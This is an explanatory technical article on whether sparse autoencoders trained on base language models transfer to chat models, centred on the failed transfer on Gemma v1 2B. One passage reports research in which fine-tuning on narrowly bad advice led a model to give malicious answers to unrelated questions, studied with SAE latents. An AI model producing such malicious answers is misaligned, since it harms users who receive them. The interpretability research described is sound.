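# Weight divergence between base and chat models as an explanation for failed sparse autoencoder transfer

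## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means for one to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code or mathematical expressions. Each SAE learns from the activity of one model. In July 2024, researchers tested whether an SAE trained on a model before instruction tuning still works on the same model afterwards. It mostly did for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for Gemma v1 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers attributed the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's two versions.

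### Base models, chat models and the residual stream

A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, but has had no instruction tuning. A chat model, also called an instruct or IT model, is a base model that has been fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this fine-tuning as typically involving supervised training on instruction data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a fixed template that separates the user's text from the model's.

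Fine-tuning of this kind changes the model's weights but not its architecture. Each layer of the chat model has the same shape as its counterpart in the base model, so an SAE built for one will run on the other without modification, though its output may be poor.

The SAEs discussed here read the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*, call it the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. A large error in the stream affects every later computation, while even a large error in a single layer's contribution does limited damage because that contribution is only a small fraction of the stream. The July 2024 researchers placed all their SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer.

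### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Write x for the residual stream vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a list of latent activations f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

`f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)`

`x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec`

The encoder first subtracts `b_dec`, a learned centre point, from its input. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of `W_enc`, where each row is the direction that one latent detects. Next, it adds `b_enc` and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A negative entry in `b_enc` therefore acts as a threshold, so that a latent is active only if its match is strong enough. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column of `W_dec` by the latent's activation, sums these columns, and adds `b_dec` back.

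An SAE has far more latents than its input has dimensions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, uses SAEs with between 16,384 and 262,144 latents on a model whose residual stream has 1,152 dimensions. Some published versions of the encoder don't subtract `b_dec` from the input. A trained SAE can compute the same things either way, because `−W_enc b_dec` is a constant that can be added to `b_enc`, as Lieberum and colleagues do after training.

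The July 2024 researchers closely followed a training recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which minimises this loss:

`L = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖`

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums each active latent's activation times the length of its decoder column. If the penalty counted only the activations, training could reduce it without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction term. A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs, for example, keep only the K largest activations at each token.

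Before any of this, the recipe multiplies all the activations in the training set by a single constant, chosen so that their average norm (length) equals the square root of the model's width. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the target is 64. The scaling is meant to give λ the same effect in different models. If activations double in length, the squared error grows fourfold while the sparsity penalty only doubles, so without scaling, the same λ would give the penalty much more weight relative to the error in a model with small activations than in one with large ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps this step unchanged in a recipe that replaces both the activation function and the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues similarly scale activations to a mean squared norm of one, and note that raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

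The scaling constant matters for transfer because it is computed from one model's activations. Lieberum and colleagues fold it into the SAE's parameters after training, so the SAE keeps the base model's constant when it is applied to the chat model. If the chat model's activations are twice as long on average, the encoder receives inputs twice as long as those it was trained on, while its biases stay the same. Recomputing the constant for the chat model would correct only a uniform change of this kind. It would not help with outlier tokens, whose norms are far above the average, because scaling every activation by the same constant doesn't change the ratio of their norms to the average.

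### Measuring a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Its units are those of the activations, which makes it awkward to compare across models, and most researchers divide it by something. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where x̄ is the mean activation:

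`FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²`

Explained variance is one minus this. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would score 0%.

Explained variance can be negative. If the activations have a variance of 100 and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 150, FVU is 1.5 and explained variance is −50%. An SAE should score at least 0% on its own training data, because it could get that by switching off every latent and setting `b_dec` to the mean, and training pushes it to do at least that well. It wasn't trained on another model's activations, so its latents can fire on the wrong inputs or far too strongly there, and the vectors they add can move x̂ further from the target than the mean is.

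Published figures for explained variance use different formulas. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs on diffusion language models, divides by the mean of ‖x‖² without first subtracting the average activation. This raises the score whenever the average is far from zero. If the squared length of the mean equals the variance, an SAE that leaves half the variance unexplained scores 50% with the average subtracted and 75% without. The SAELens library, which the July 2024 researchers used for training, has computed the ratio for each token and then averaged, which gives extra weight to tokens close to the mean. Small differences between papers are therefore not very meaningful.

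These metrics all apply to the vector itself. To measure how the errors affect the model's predictions, researchers splice the SAE's reconstruction into a forward pass in place of the original activation, run the remaining layers, and record how much the cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction rises. Lieberum and colleagues use this rise as their primary measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one.

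Loss recovered puts the rise on a scale. It needs three losses: the clean one, the one with the reconstruction spliced in, and the one after setting the activation to zero. The documentation of AI Safety Foundation's *reconstruction score* defines it as the zeroed loss minus the spliced loss, divided by the zeroed loss minus the clean loss. For Mistral 7B Instruct with the SAE from the base model, the clean loss was 1.70, the spliced loss 1.80 and the zeroed loss 10.37:

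`(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%`

That sounds nearly perfect partly because the baseline is so easy to beat. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the model had computed about the text, and the resulting loss of 10.37 is what a uniform guess over Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would get. Against this baseline, a splice that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57 would still recover 90%, although the model would now give the correct token less than half the probability it gave before (as a geometric mean). The July 2024 researchers themselves called the zero baseline very unrealistic. The increase in loss is the safer measure. Loss recovered is most useful when it is low or negative, and it is negative when the reconstruction does more harm than zeroing the activation.

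### What counts as transfer

An SAE trained on one model transfers to another if it reconstructs the second model's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that model. The July 2024 results for Mistral 7B include the full comparison, measured on ordinary web and book text with outlier tokens removed.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
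|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 96.82% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |

The last two rows compare the base SAE with the chat model's own SAE, both on the chat model. Splicing in the base SAE raises the loss by only 0.02 more than splicing in the chat model's own. The base SAE also activates 25 more latents per token and explains about eight percentage points less of the variance. It therefore transfers almost perfectly by the splicing measure, but noticeably less well by explained variance. Lieberum and colleagues found the same difference between the two measures on Gemma 2 9B. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the base model already had and adds a few chat-specific ones, which a base SAE misses but which have little effect on next-token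 prediction. There is no agreed cut-off for "about as well", so mild cases are ambiguous, though this hardly matters for a failure as large as Gemma v1 2B's.

Whether an SAE counts as transferring also depends on what it is compared with. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model added 0.8631 to the loss on that model and 0.8860 on the chat model, and concludes that the SAE can transfer. This is good evidence that the SAE works almost as well on the chat model as on the base model, but it doesn't show whether an SAE trained on the chat model would have done better.

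The text also complicates transfer, because chat models usually process conversations and base SAEs usually train on web pages. Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of text and model on six pairs of models. Switching from pre-training text to chat text while keeping the base model raised FVU by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. Anyone who changes the text and the model together will attribute some of the text's effect to fine-tuning.

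Transfer in this sense means that the SAE still reconstructs activations well, which does not show that its latents keep their meaning. Even on a single model, an SAE can reconstruct well without learning meaningful latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baseline SAEs with partly frozen parameters matched the explained variance of fully trained ReLU SAEs. A failed reconstruction is more informative, because if x̂ is far from x, the active latents do not describe what the model computed.

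### Why anyone reuses an SAE

The main reason to transfer SAEs is that training new ones takes so much computation and storage. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs for their main release, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. This took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. The successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December, involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Developers fine-tune the same base model many times, and few have the resources to train a new suite for each version. Even partial transfer greatly reduces the training needed. In the July 2024 study, researchers trained their base SAE for Mistral further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations and got results close to those of a chat SAE trained from scratch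 on 800 million.

A second reason is that a fixed SAE lets us compare the model before and after fine-tuning using the same latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues that since the SAE does not change, any change in its latents must come from the model. This is correct, but the latents are only useful for comparison while the SAE still reconstructs both models' activations.

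OpenAI has used the method on GPT-4o, a production model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to post-trained versions. They wanted to know why fine-tuning on narrowly bad material, such as incorrect car-maintenance advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared latent activations before and after the fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" latent whose increase cleanly separated the misaligned models in their study from the aligned ones. They noted that this approach depends on the model's representations staying similar, which they expected because the fine-tuning was brief, and that more extensive training might require other tools.

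Later papers have used base-model SAEs during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses an SAE trained only on base-model activations as one of its baselines for tracking a model's drift across checkpoints. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a single SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base throughout reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and checks whether it remains valid. After training, 94.3 to 97.1% of the thousand most frequently active latents were still in the top thousand. However, it measures reconstruction by cosine similarity, which compares only direction and so would not detect an error in the reconstruction's norm.

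Anyone who uses a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned model assumes that the two models are still similar enough for the SAE to work. According to the July 2024 explanation, SAEs failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B because the two models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. If so, weight distance appears to offer a warning of when that assumption is wrong. But did the weight divergence cause the failure, and can a measure of weight distance predict whether an SAE will transfer before anyone runs it?

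## The failure on Gemma v1 2B

Two studies from 2024 document the failure on Gemma v1 2B. In July, researchers found it with SAEs they had trained themselves. Later that year, three participants in an AI safety course found it again with someone else's SAE, at a different layer, on a coding model built from Gemma's chat model.

### The July 2024 comparison

For each of three model pairs, the July researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer (16 in Mistral, 13 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma). The Mistral SAEs have about 131,000 latents and the other four have 32,768. All six were trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The researchers then ran each SAE on both models in its pair and scored it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, with no chat formatting.

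Every run used the same kind of text, so the text can't explain why an SAE does well on one model and badly on the other. The scores also exclude outlier tokens, which made up 0.19% of the tokens in each Gemma model and were all BOS tokens. The Gemma rows below therefore describe how the SAEs handle ordinary tokens.

| Pair | SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
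|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Base | 22 | 74.4% | 2.29 | 2.65 | 96.58% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | Base | 44 | 69.9% | 2.29 | 2.67 | 96.47% |
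| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat | Chat | 27 | 76.1% | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.75% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base | Chat | 18 | 59.2% | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.64% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | Base | 39 | 77.6% | 2.11 | 2.56 | 95.63% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat | Base | 6,928 | −266,213% | 2.11 | 98.30 | −832% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat | Chat | 60 | 79.1% | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | Chat | 219 | −1,499% | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% |

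Each Gemma SAE works as well on its own model as any SAE in the table. The chat SAE explains 79.1% of the variance in the chat model's activations, and splicing it in raises the loss by only 0.06, the smallest increase of all twelve runs. The base SAE has an explained variance of −1,499% on the same activations and raises the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, so the probability the chat model assigns to the correct token falls to about a thousandth of its previous value (as a geometric mean). The equivalent swap on Mistral reduces that probability by about a tenth.

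The opposite swap is far worse. Splicing the chat SAE into the base model raises the loss to 98.30. Setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12.45, the same as a uniform guess over Gemma's 256,000 tokens. A loss so far above that of uniform guessing means the model assigns very high probability to wrong tokens.

In the Qwen rows, the base SAE explains 17 percentage points less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own SAE, yet it raises the loss by less when spliced in (0.24 against 0.43). One possible reason is that the chat model predicts web text less well than the base model, with a clean loss of 2.99 against 2.29, and a reconstruction made of base-model directions moves it partway back towards the base model's behavior. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction, although the two measures agree for Gemma.

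The clean losses also give a rough idea of how much fine-tuning changed each model's behaviour on this text. The chat version's loss is higher than the base version's by 0.19 in Mistral, 0.70 in Qwen and 1.02 in Gemma. Qwen changed about two-thirds as much as Gemma, but its SAEs still transferred. These rows don't show the partial failure we would expect in Qwen if only the size of the behavioural change mattered.

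Defects in the Gemma SAEs do not seem to explain the failure, because neither SAE does badly on the model it was trained on. The training runs could still differ in some way, since one contributor trained the Gemma SAEs and another trained the Mistral and Qwen SAEs. The chat model's activations at this layer are not especially hard to reconstruct either. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* describes a separate SAE for the same chat model at layer 9, trained on 120 million tokens of web text, which uses only 20 active latents per token.

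The July report called Gemma v1 2B "unusually cursed" and attributed the failed transfer to the divergence between its base and chat weights. The researchers released their SAEs for Mistral and Qwen but not for Gemma, so outsiders can't easily rerun the comparison. They also presented the work as an interim report and studied one layer per model.

Later papers sometimes overlook this exception. *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on more efficient SAE training, cites the July study as showing that SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma 1, but the table shows the opposite. The confusion may come from Gemma 2, where transfer does work. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs transfer on Gemma 2 9B, and Galichin and colleagues found the same on both the 2B and 9B versions, so the failure is not general to Gemma models.

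### Overshoot rather than missing detail

With explained variance scores of −1,499% and −266,213% on Gemma v1 2B, the SAE must be adding something wrong to its reconstructions, not just missing features. Fine-tuning might add features that the dictionary has no latents for, and the reconstruction would then lack those parts of the activation. But as long as `b_dec` is close to the average activation, this kind of error can't push explained variance much below 0%, the score of an SAE with every latent off. The Mistral and Qwen scores, which fall by 5 to 17 points when the SAEs are swapped, are consistent with missing features.

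The scores also put a lower limit on how much it adds. An explained variance of −1,499% is an FVU of about 16, so the squared error is 16 times the variance. Taking square roots, the typical error is four times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average. A reconstruction can't be that far from its target while staying close to the average. By the triangle inequality:

`distance(x̂, x̄) ≥ distance(x̂, x) − distance(x, x̄)`

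The right-hand side is 4 − 1 = 3, so the base SAE's reconstructions lie, in root-mean-square terms, at least three times as far from the chat model's average activation as the real activations do. For the chat SAE on the base model, FVU is about 2,663 and its square root is about 52, so the reconstructions lie at least 50 times as far from the base model's average activation as the real activations do.

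There is another way to get a large negative score. If fine-tuning had moved the average activation a long way, even an SAE with every latent off would score below zero, because `b_dec` would be in the wrong place. To produce −1,499% on its own, the chat model's average would have to be almost four times as far from `b_dec` as a typical activation is from the average. Some displacement may well contribute. It is an unlikely explanation for the whole failure, though, since the distance between two averages is the same in both directions. If each SAE's `b_dec` sits near its own model's average, displacement alone should give similar squared errors whichever way the SAEs are swapped. The actual errors are 40,534 for the base SAE on the chat model and 855,916 for the chat SAE on the base model. (This comparison assumes the same units for both, and the two models' activations may have had different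 scaling constants.)

The latent counts support the same conclusion. When the chat SAE runs on the base model, an average of 6,928 latents are active per token, about a fifth of the dictionary, compared with 39 for the base model's own SAE. The latents were trained to work in small groups, so their decoder columns were never optimized to be summed by the thousand.

The base SAE on the chat model is a less extreme case. It has 219 active latents, between three and four times the chat SAE's 60 but under 1% of the dictionary. The Mistral base SAE has 126 active latents on its chat model and does no harm. The number of active latents probably can't account for an error 134 times the chat SAE's, so many of them must also be firing too strongly, or in combinations that push the output in the wrong direction.

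### Prompts and replies

To test the SAEs on conversations as well, the researchers took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models, and had the chat models answer them, always choosing the most likely next token. They scored the SAEs separately on the instructions and the answers, splicing in the reconstruction only at the positions they were scoring. Outlier tokens stayed out. The Gemma chat model gave these results:

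| Text | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | Chat | 79 | 70.8% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Replies | Base | 371 | −4,517% | 0.32 | 19.45 |
| User prompts | Chat | 66 | 74.4% | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| User prompts | Base | 735 | −13,574% | 6.43 | 46.40 |

The clean loss on replies is very low because the model is predicting text it has just generated. Replacing the activation with the base SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 19.45, well above the 12.73 from zeroing the activation. On the Pile, the same SAE still recovered about a quarter of the loss added by zeroing.

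Fifty instructions is a small sample, but the other two model pairs show that the text did not cause the failure on Gemma. On Mistral's replies, the base SAE adds 0.33 to the loss and the chat SAE adds 0.30. On Qwen's replies, they add 0.69 and 0.58, respectively.

The researchers point out that the loss on user prompts is hard to interpret because instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what the user writes. Splicing in the Qwen base SAE even lowers the loss there, from 4.20 to 3.69. Explained variance doesn't have this problem. By that measure, the Gemma base SAE does worst on user prompts, which is where someone would use it to study how Gemma's chat model handles a request. Its error relative to the variance is more than eight times as large there as on the Pile.

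### A second study with another team's SAE

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) wrote *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* as a project for a course by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. They had no time to train SAEs, so they used two public ones for base models: Joseph Bloom's for Gemma v1 2B, with 16,384 latents at layer 6, and Josh Engels's for Mistral 7B, with 65,536 latents at layer 8.

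They applied these to models fine-tuned for particular skills. The Mistral model was MetaMath, which other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems directly from the base model. The Gemma model was a Python fine-tune of Gemma 2B instruct, so it had been instruction-tuned before it was trained on code. In both cases the fine-tuning had updated every layer. If the layers below the SAE had stayed frozen, the SAE would have received the same activations as before and transferred trivially.

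Before running the SAEs, Kutsyk and colleagues fed the same text to the base and fine-tuned models and compared the activations token by token. The mean cosine similarity was 0.965 for Mistral (an angle of about 15 degrees) and 0.669 for Gemma (about 48 degrees). The Gemma similarities also varied much more from token to token. In both pairs, the two models' activations were nearly the same on the first token, and the similarity settled at a lower level within a few tokens. The straight-line distances between activations centred on about 120 for Gemma and were mostly small for Mistral.

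They then scored each SAE on about 256,000 tokens from its own training data, with both the base model and the fine-tuned one. They removed outlier tokens when computing the loss and explained variance, using thresholds close to those of the July researchers. They counted a latent as dead if it never became active in the sample.

| Model | L0 | Clean loss | Increase in loss | Explained variance | Dead latents |
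|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83 | 1.78 | 0.15 | 68% | 0.76% |
| Mistral 7B MetaMath | 90 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.64% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 54 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 97% | 48.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B Python | 85 | 3.29 | 4.21 | −1,027% | 0.1% |

The Mistral SAE's explained variance falls from 0.68 to 0.58, and it otherwise performs much as before. For Gemma, explained variance falls from 0.97 to −10.27. By the same triangle inequality, the reconstructions lie more than twice as far from the average as the real activations do, so they overshoot again.

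This result is useful mainly because it shares so little with the July one. The SAE came from a different person and sat at a different layer, yet the failure has the same form and roughly the same size. That makes a fault in the July researchers' own Gemma SAEs a very unlikely explanation. The two studies share the Gemma base model and the instruct model that Google made from it.

### What happened to the individual latents

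The last column of the table shows that nearly half of the Gemma SAE's latents, about 7,900, never became active on the base model, but almost all of these did on the Python model. Kutsyk and colleagues sampled 100 of these newly active latents and found that none had an activation above 1.1, which they took as a sign that the latents respond only slightly.

They also computed an "activation error" for each of these latents, which is the average difference between the logarithms of its activations in the two models, with 10⁻¹⁰ standing in for zero. The mean was 0.025. Because 10⁻¹⁰ is so small, any activity on a token, weak or strong, adds roughly ten to the sum. The measure therefore mostly counts how often a latent is active, and 0.025 corresponds to about one token in 400. If the sample is typical, the reawakened latents contribute around 20 active latents per token, or about two-thirds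 of the rise in L0 from 54 to 85. But they activate weakly, so most of the overshoot probably comes from latents already in use on the base model.

Those latents changed too. A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. The correlation between the logarithms of the latents' densities in the two models was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.47 for Gemma. On a logarithmic scale, the strengths of all the non-zero activations formed a bell curve for Mistral both before and after fine-tuning. Gemma's bell curve turned into a distribution with three peaks, for which the authors had no good explanation.

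A latent could keep its density and still respond to entirely different tokens. To check for this, the authors took 1,000 latents from each SAE, excluding very rare and very common ones, and correlated each latent's activations on the base model with its activations on the fine-tuned model over the same tokens. The mean correlation was 0.39 for Gemma and 0.958 for Mistral, so Mistral's latents respond to nearly the same tokens in both models.

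About 10% of the Gemma latents nevertheless had a correlation above 0.8. The authors suggest that these latents might still be interpretable in the fine-tuned model even though the overall reconstruction failed, but they note that the result could be noise. They did not examine what these latents respond to.

There are two reasons to share their caution. First, the sample included latents active on as few as one token in 100,000, which is two or three tokens in the whole data set, and a correlation based on so few can be high by chance. Second, outlier tokens were removed only when measuring the loss and explained variance. The first token's activation is nearly the same in both Gemma models, so a latent that fires very strongly there could get a high correlation even if its activations differ between the models on the rest of the text. Repeating the test without the first token, and only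 on latents with at least a few hundred active tokens, would show how much of the 10% is real.

A second comparison gave a more encouraging figure, but it is not evidence that the fine-tuned model still uses the SAE's decoder directions. The authors multiplied each latent's decoder direction by each model's final weight matrix to compute the latent's direct effect on output probabilities. The mean correlation between the two Gemma models was 0.952. The authors later added a correction to the post. Both calculations use decoder directions from the same SAE, so the high correlation only means that the final matrix changed little.

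The study has other limits that affect how far its Gemma result can be taken:

- The Python model had been through two rounds of fine-tuning, and the authors did not test the instruct model in between. They can't say how much of the damage came from the code training. The July results suggest that instruction tuning alone would have been enough.
- They tested one layer in each of two models. Mistral and Gemma also differ in size, in the fine-tuning data and in the quality of the borrowed SAEs, one of which had almost half its latents dead from the start.
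- All the text came from the base SAEs' training data. The authors did not test the Python model on Python or the mathematics model on mathematics.
- They trained no SAE on either fine-tuned model, so the comparison is with the base model's scores and not with what a dedicated SAE would achieve.

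## How changed weights lead to a failed reconstruction

An SAE takes activations as input, so different weights can harm its reconstructions only by producing different activations. The July 2024 explanation therefore holds for Gemma v1 2B only if the weight change caused a large shift in the activations, and the shift was of a kind that an SAE handles badly. A large weight change does not guarantee either condition.

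### From weights to activations

Take one weight matrix W in the base model and its input x. Fine-tuning changes the matrix to W + dW. Earlier layers have changed too, so the input is now x + d, where d is the shift inherited from those layers. The output changes by:

`(W + dW)(x + d) − Wx = dW x + W d + dW d`

The first term is the effect of the weight change on the old input. The second is the inherited shift, passed on by the old weights. The third is the product of the two changes, and is tiny when both are small. The formula is exact only for a single matrix, because a real layer also applies nonlinear functions between its matrices.

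Because layers only add to the residual stream, the shift at a given layer is the sum of the changes in every earlier output, plus any change in the token embeddings. Each layer adds two outputs, one from attention and one from the feed-forward network (MLP), so nine layers make eighteen additions. If the eighteen changes are equally long, their sum is about 4.2 times as long as one of them (the square root of 18) when they point in unrelated directions, and 18 times as long when they all point the same way.

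*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* shows this build-up in the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on 2,000 logical reasoning examples. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.996 at layer 7, 0.992 at layer 13 and 0.960 at layer 22. If the activations kept their length, they shifted by about 9%, 13% and 28% of that length. Similarity also fell from each of these layers to the next when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics or refusals, but these results cover only three layers of one small model.

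Normalisation layers limit how much a shift affects later layers. Before each attention block or MLP, the model copies the residual stream vector and divides the copy by its root-mean-square size. If a shift only makes the vector longer, the division cancels it and the next layer's computation is unchanged, but an SAE on the raw stream still receives the longer vector. If a shift changes the vector's direction, it affects the next layer less when the original vector is longer. A perpendicular shift of length 5 turns a vector of length 50 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 500 by about 0.6 degrees.

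### The same weight change can have very different effects

Suppose W takes inputs of width 2,048, as in Gemma v1 2B, and dW has norm ε (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the entries of dW are random, each row is nearly perpendicular to x, and the typical shift is:

`‖dW x‖ ≈ ε ‖x‖ / √2048`

The change could instead be a rank-one matrix aligned with the input, `dW = ε u vᵀ`, where v is the unit vector along x and u is any unit vector. Its norm is still ε, but the shift now has length `ε ‖x‖`, about 45 times its previous length, since the square root of 2,048 is 45.3. If v were perpendicular to every input the layer receives, a change of the same norm would produce no shift.

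Fine-tuning is closer to the aligned case than to the random one. The gradient for W is a sum over training tokens of the output error vector times the transpose of the input x, so under plain gradient descent each row of dW is a weighted sum of the inputs that the layer received during fine-tuning. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, which makes the alignment less exact. The same dW can therefore produce a large shift on text that resembles the fine-tuning data and a small one on other text.

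Alignment between input and matrix also matters inside a single model. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found that tokens acquire very high norms when they align with the input direction that a module stretches most.

In the extreme case, changing a single weight can severely damage a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08. Some of those weights were larger than the super weight, so zeroing all 7,000 moved the model further in weight space but did far less damage.

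They traced the damage through an early MLP. One hidden unit there takes an unusually large value, the super weight multiplies it, and the product is added to a single coordinate of the residual stream. This huge value then stays the same size through the rest of the model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes the same route, in which hidden unit 7890 responds strongly to the first token and writes into outlier coordinates such as 2533. Yu and colleagues list the same two coordinates for the super weight of Llama 2 7B. Restoring the huge value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so its loss accounts for only part of the damage.

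In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the published coordinates. In five others, including the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B, they zeroed the two largest MLP output weights with no effect. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. It doesn't prove that those five models lack super weights, since the original method locates them by spikes in activations, not by weight size.

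Zeroing a weight is much cruder than fine-tuning it, but Subramanian and colleagues also compared the effects of training different weights in OLMo-1B, a small open model. Training only the 4,096 weights they had ranked as super weights cut the model's accuracy on science questions from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%. The comparison controls for the number of weights trained but not for how far they moved, and they ran the random version only once.

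None of this shows that a super weight was involved in Gemma v1 2B. The published list of super weights includes no Gemma models, and instruction tuning left the super weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B at the same coordinates. Activations can also be fragile without a super weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) found that restoring the super weight in Llama 2 7B after heavy compression was necessary but not sufficient to recover the activations, and that a layer with no super weight behaved in much the same way.

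### From activations to reconstruction error

Now apply the SAE to the shifted activation x + d. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a one for each latent that is active on x and a zero for every other. If the same latents are active on x + d, the ReLU makes no difference to the comparison and the biases cancel:

`new error = old error + (I − W_dec D W_enc) d`

The matrix `W_dec D W_enc` is the SAE's response to the shift. Whatever the response fails to reproduce goes into the error.

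An SAE reconstructs most of a shift along the decoder direction of an active latent. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model represent "this is Python code" more strongly, and the SAE has an active latent for it. The latent's activation rises and the decoder adds roughly the same amount to the reconstruction, so the error barely changes. The match is inexact because the latent's encoder and decoder directions differ and other active latents also respond slightly.

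The SAE fails to reconstruct most other shifts. The rank of the response matrix is at most the number of active latents, which averages 39 for the Gemma base SAE on the base model. If the shift d points in a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, only about 2% of its squared length lies in the space spanned by 39 encoder directions, so nearly all of d becomes reconstruction error.

When an SAE fails to reconstruct a shift in the activations, the squared error grows by the shift's squared length, provided the shift is unrelated to the existing error. A shift half as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average therefore lowers explained variance by 25 percentage points. A shift no longer than this typical distance can produce scores like those on Gemma v1 2B only if the SAE amplifies it.

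Latents that are already active can amplify a shift in the activations. A latent learns to respond to variation that occurs in the base model's activations. Its encoder direction may also have a large component along a direction in which those activations hardly vary, since this doesn't increase the training loss. If fine-tuning moves the activations along that direction, the latent's activation changes by a large, spurious amount, and the decoder adds this error to the reconstruction.

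Newly opened latents can amplify the shift more, because each brings a further decoder column into the output. Suppose every latent in a dictionary has a random unit vector as both its encoder and its decoder direction. When a shift opens m of these latents, their columns partly cancel, but on average they add m/2,048 times the shift to the output. Opening 6,928 latents, the number active per token when the Gemma chat SAE runs on the base model, would add about 3.4 times the shift.

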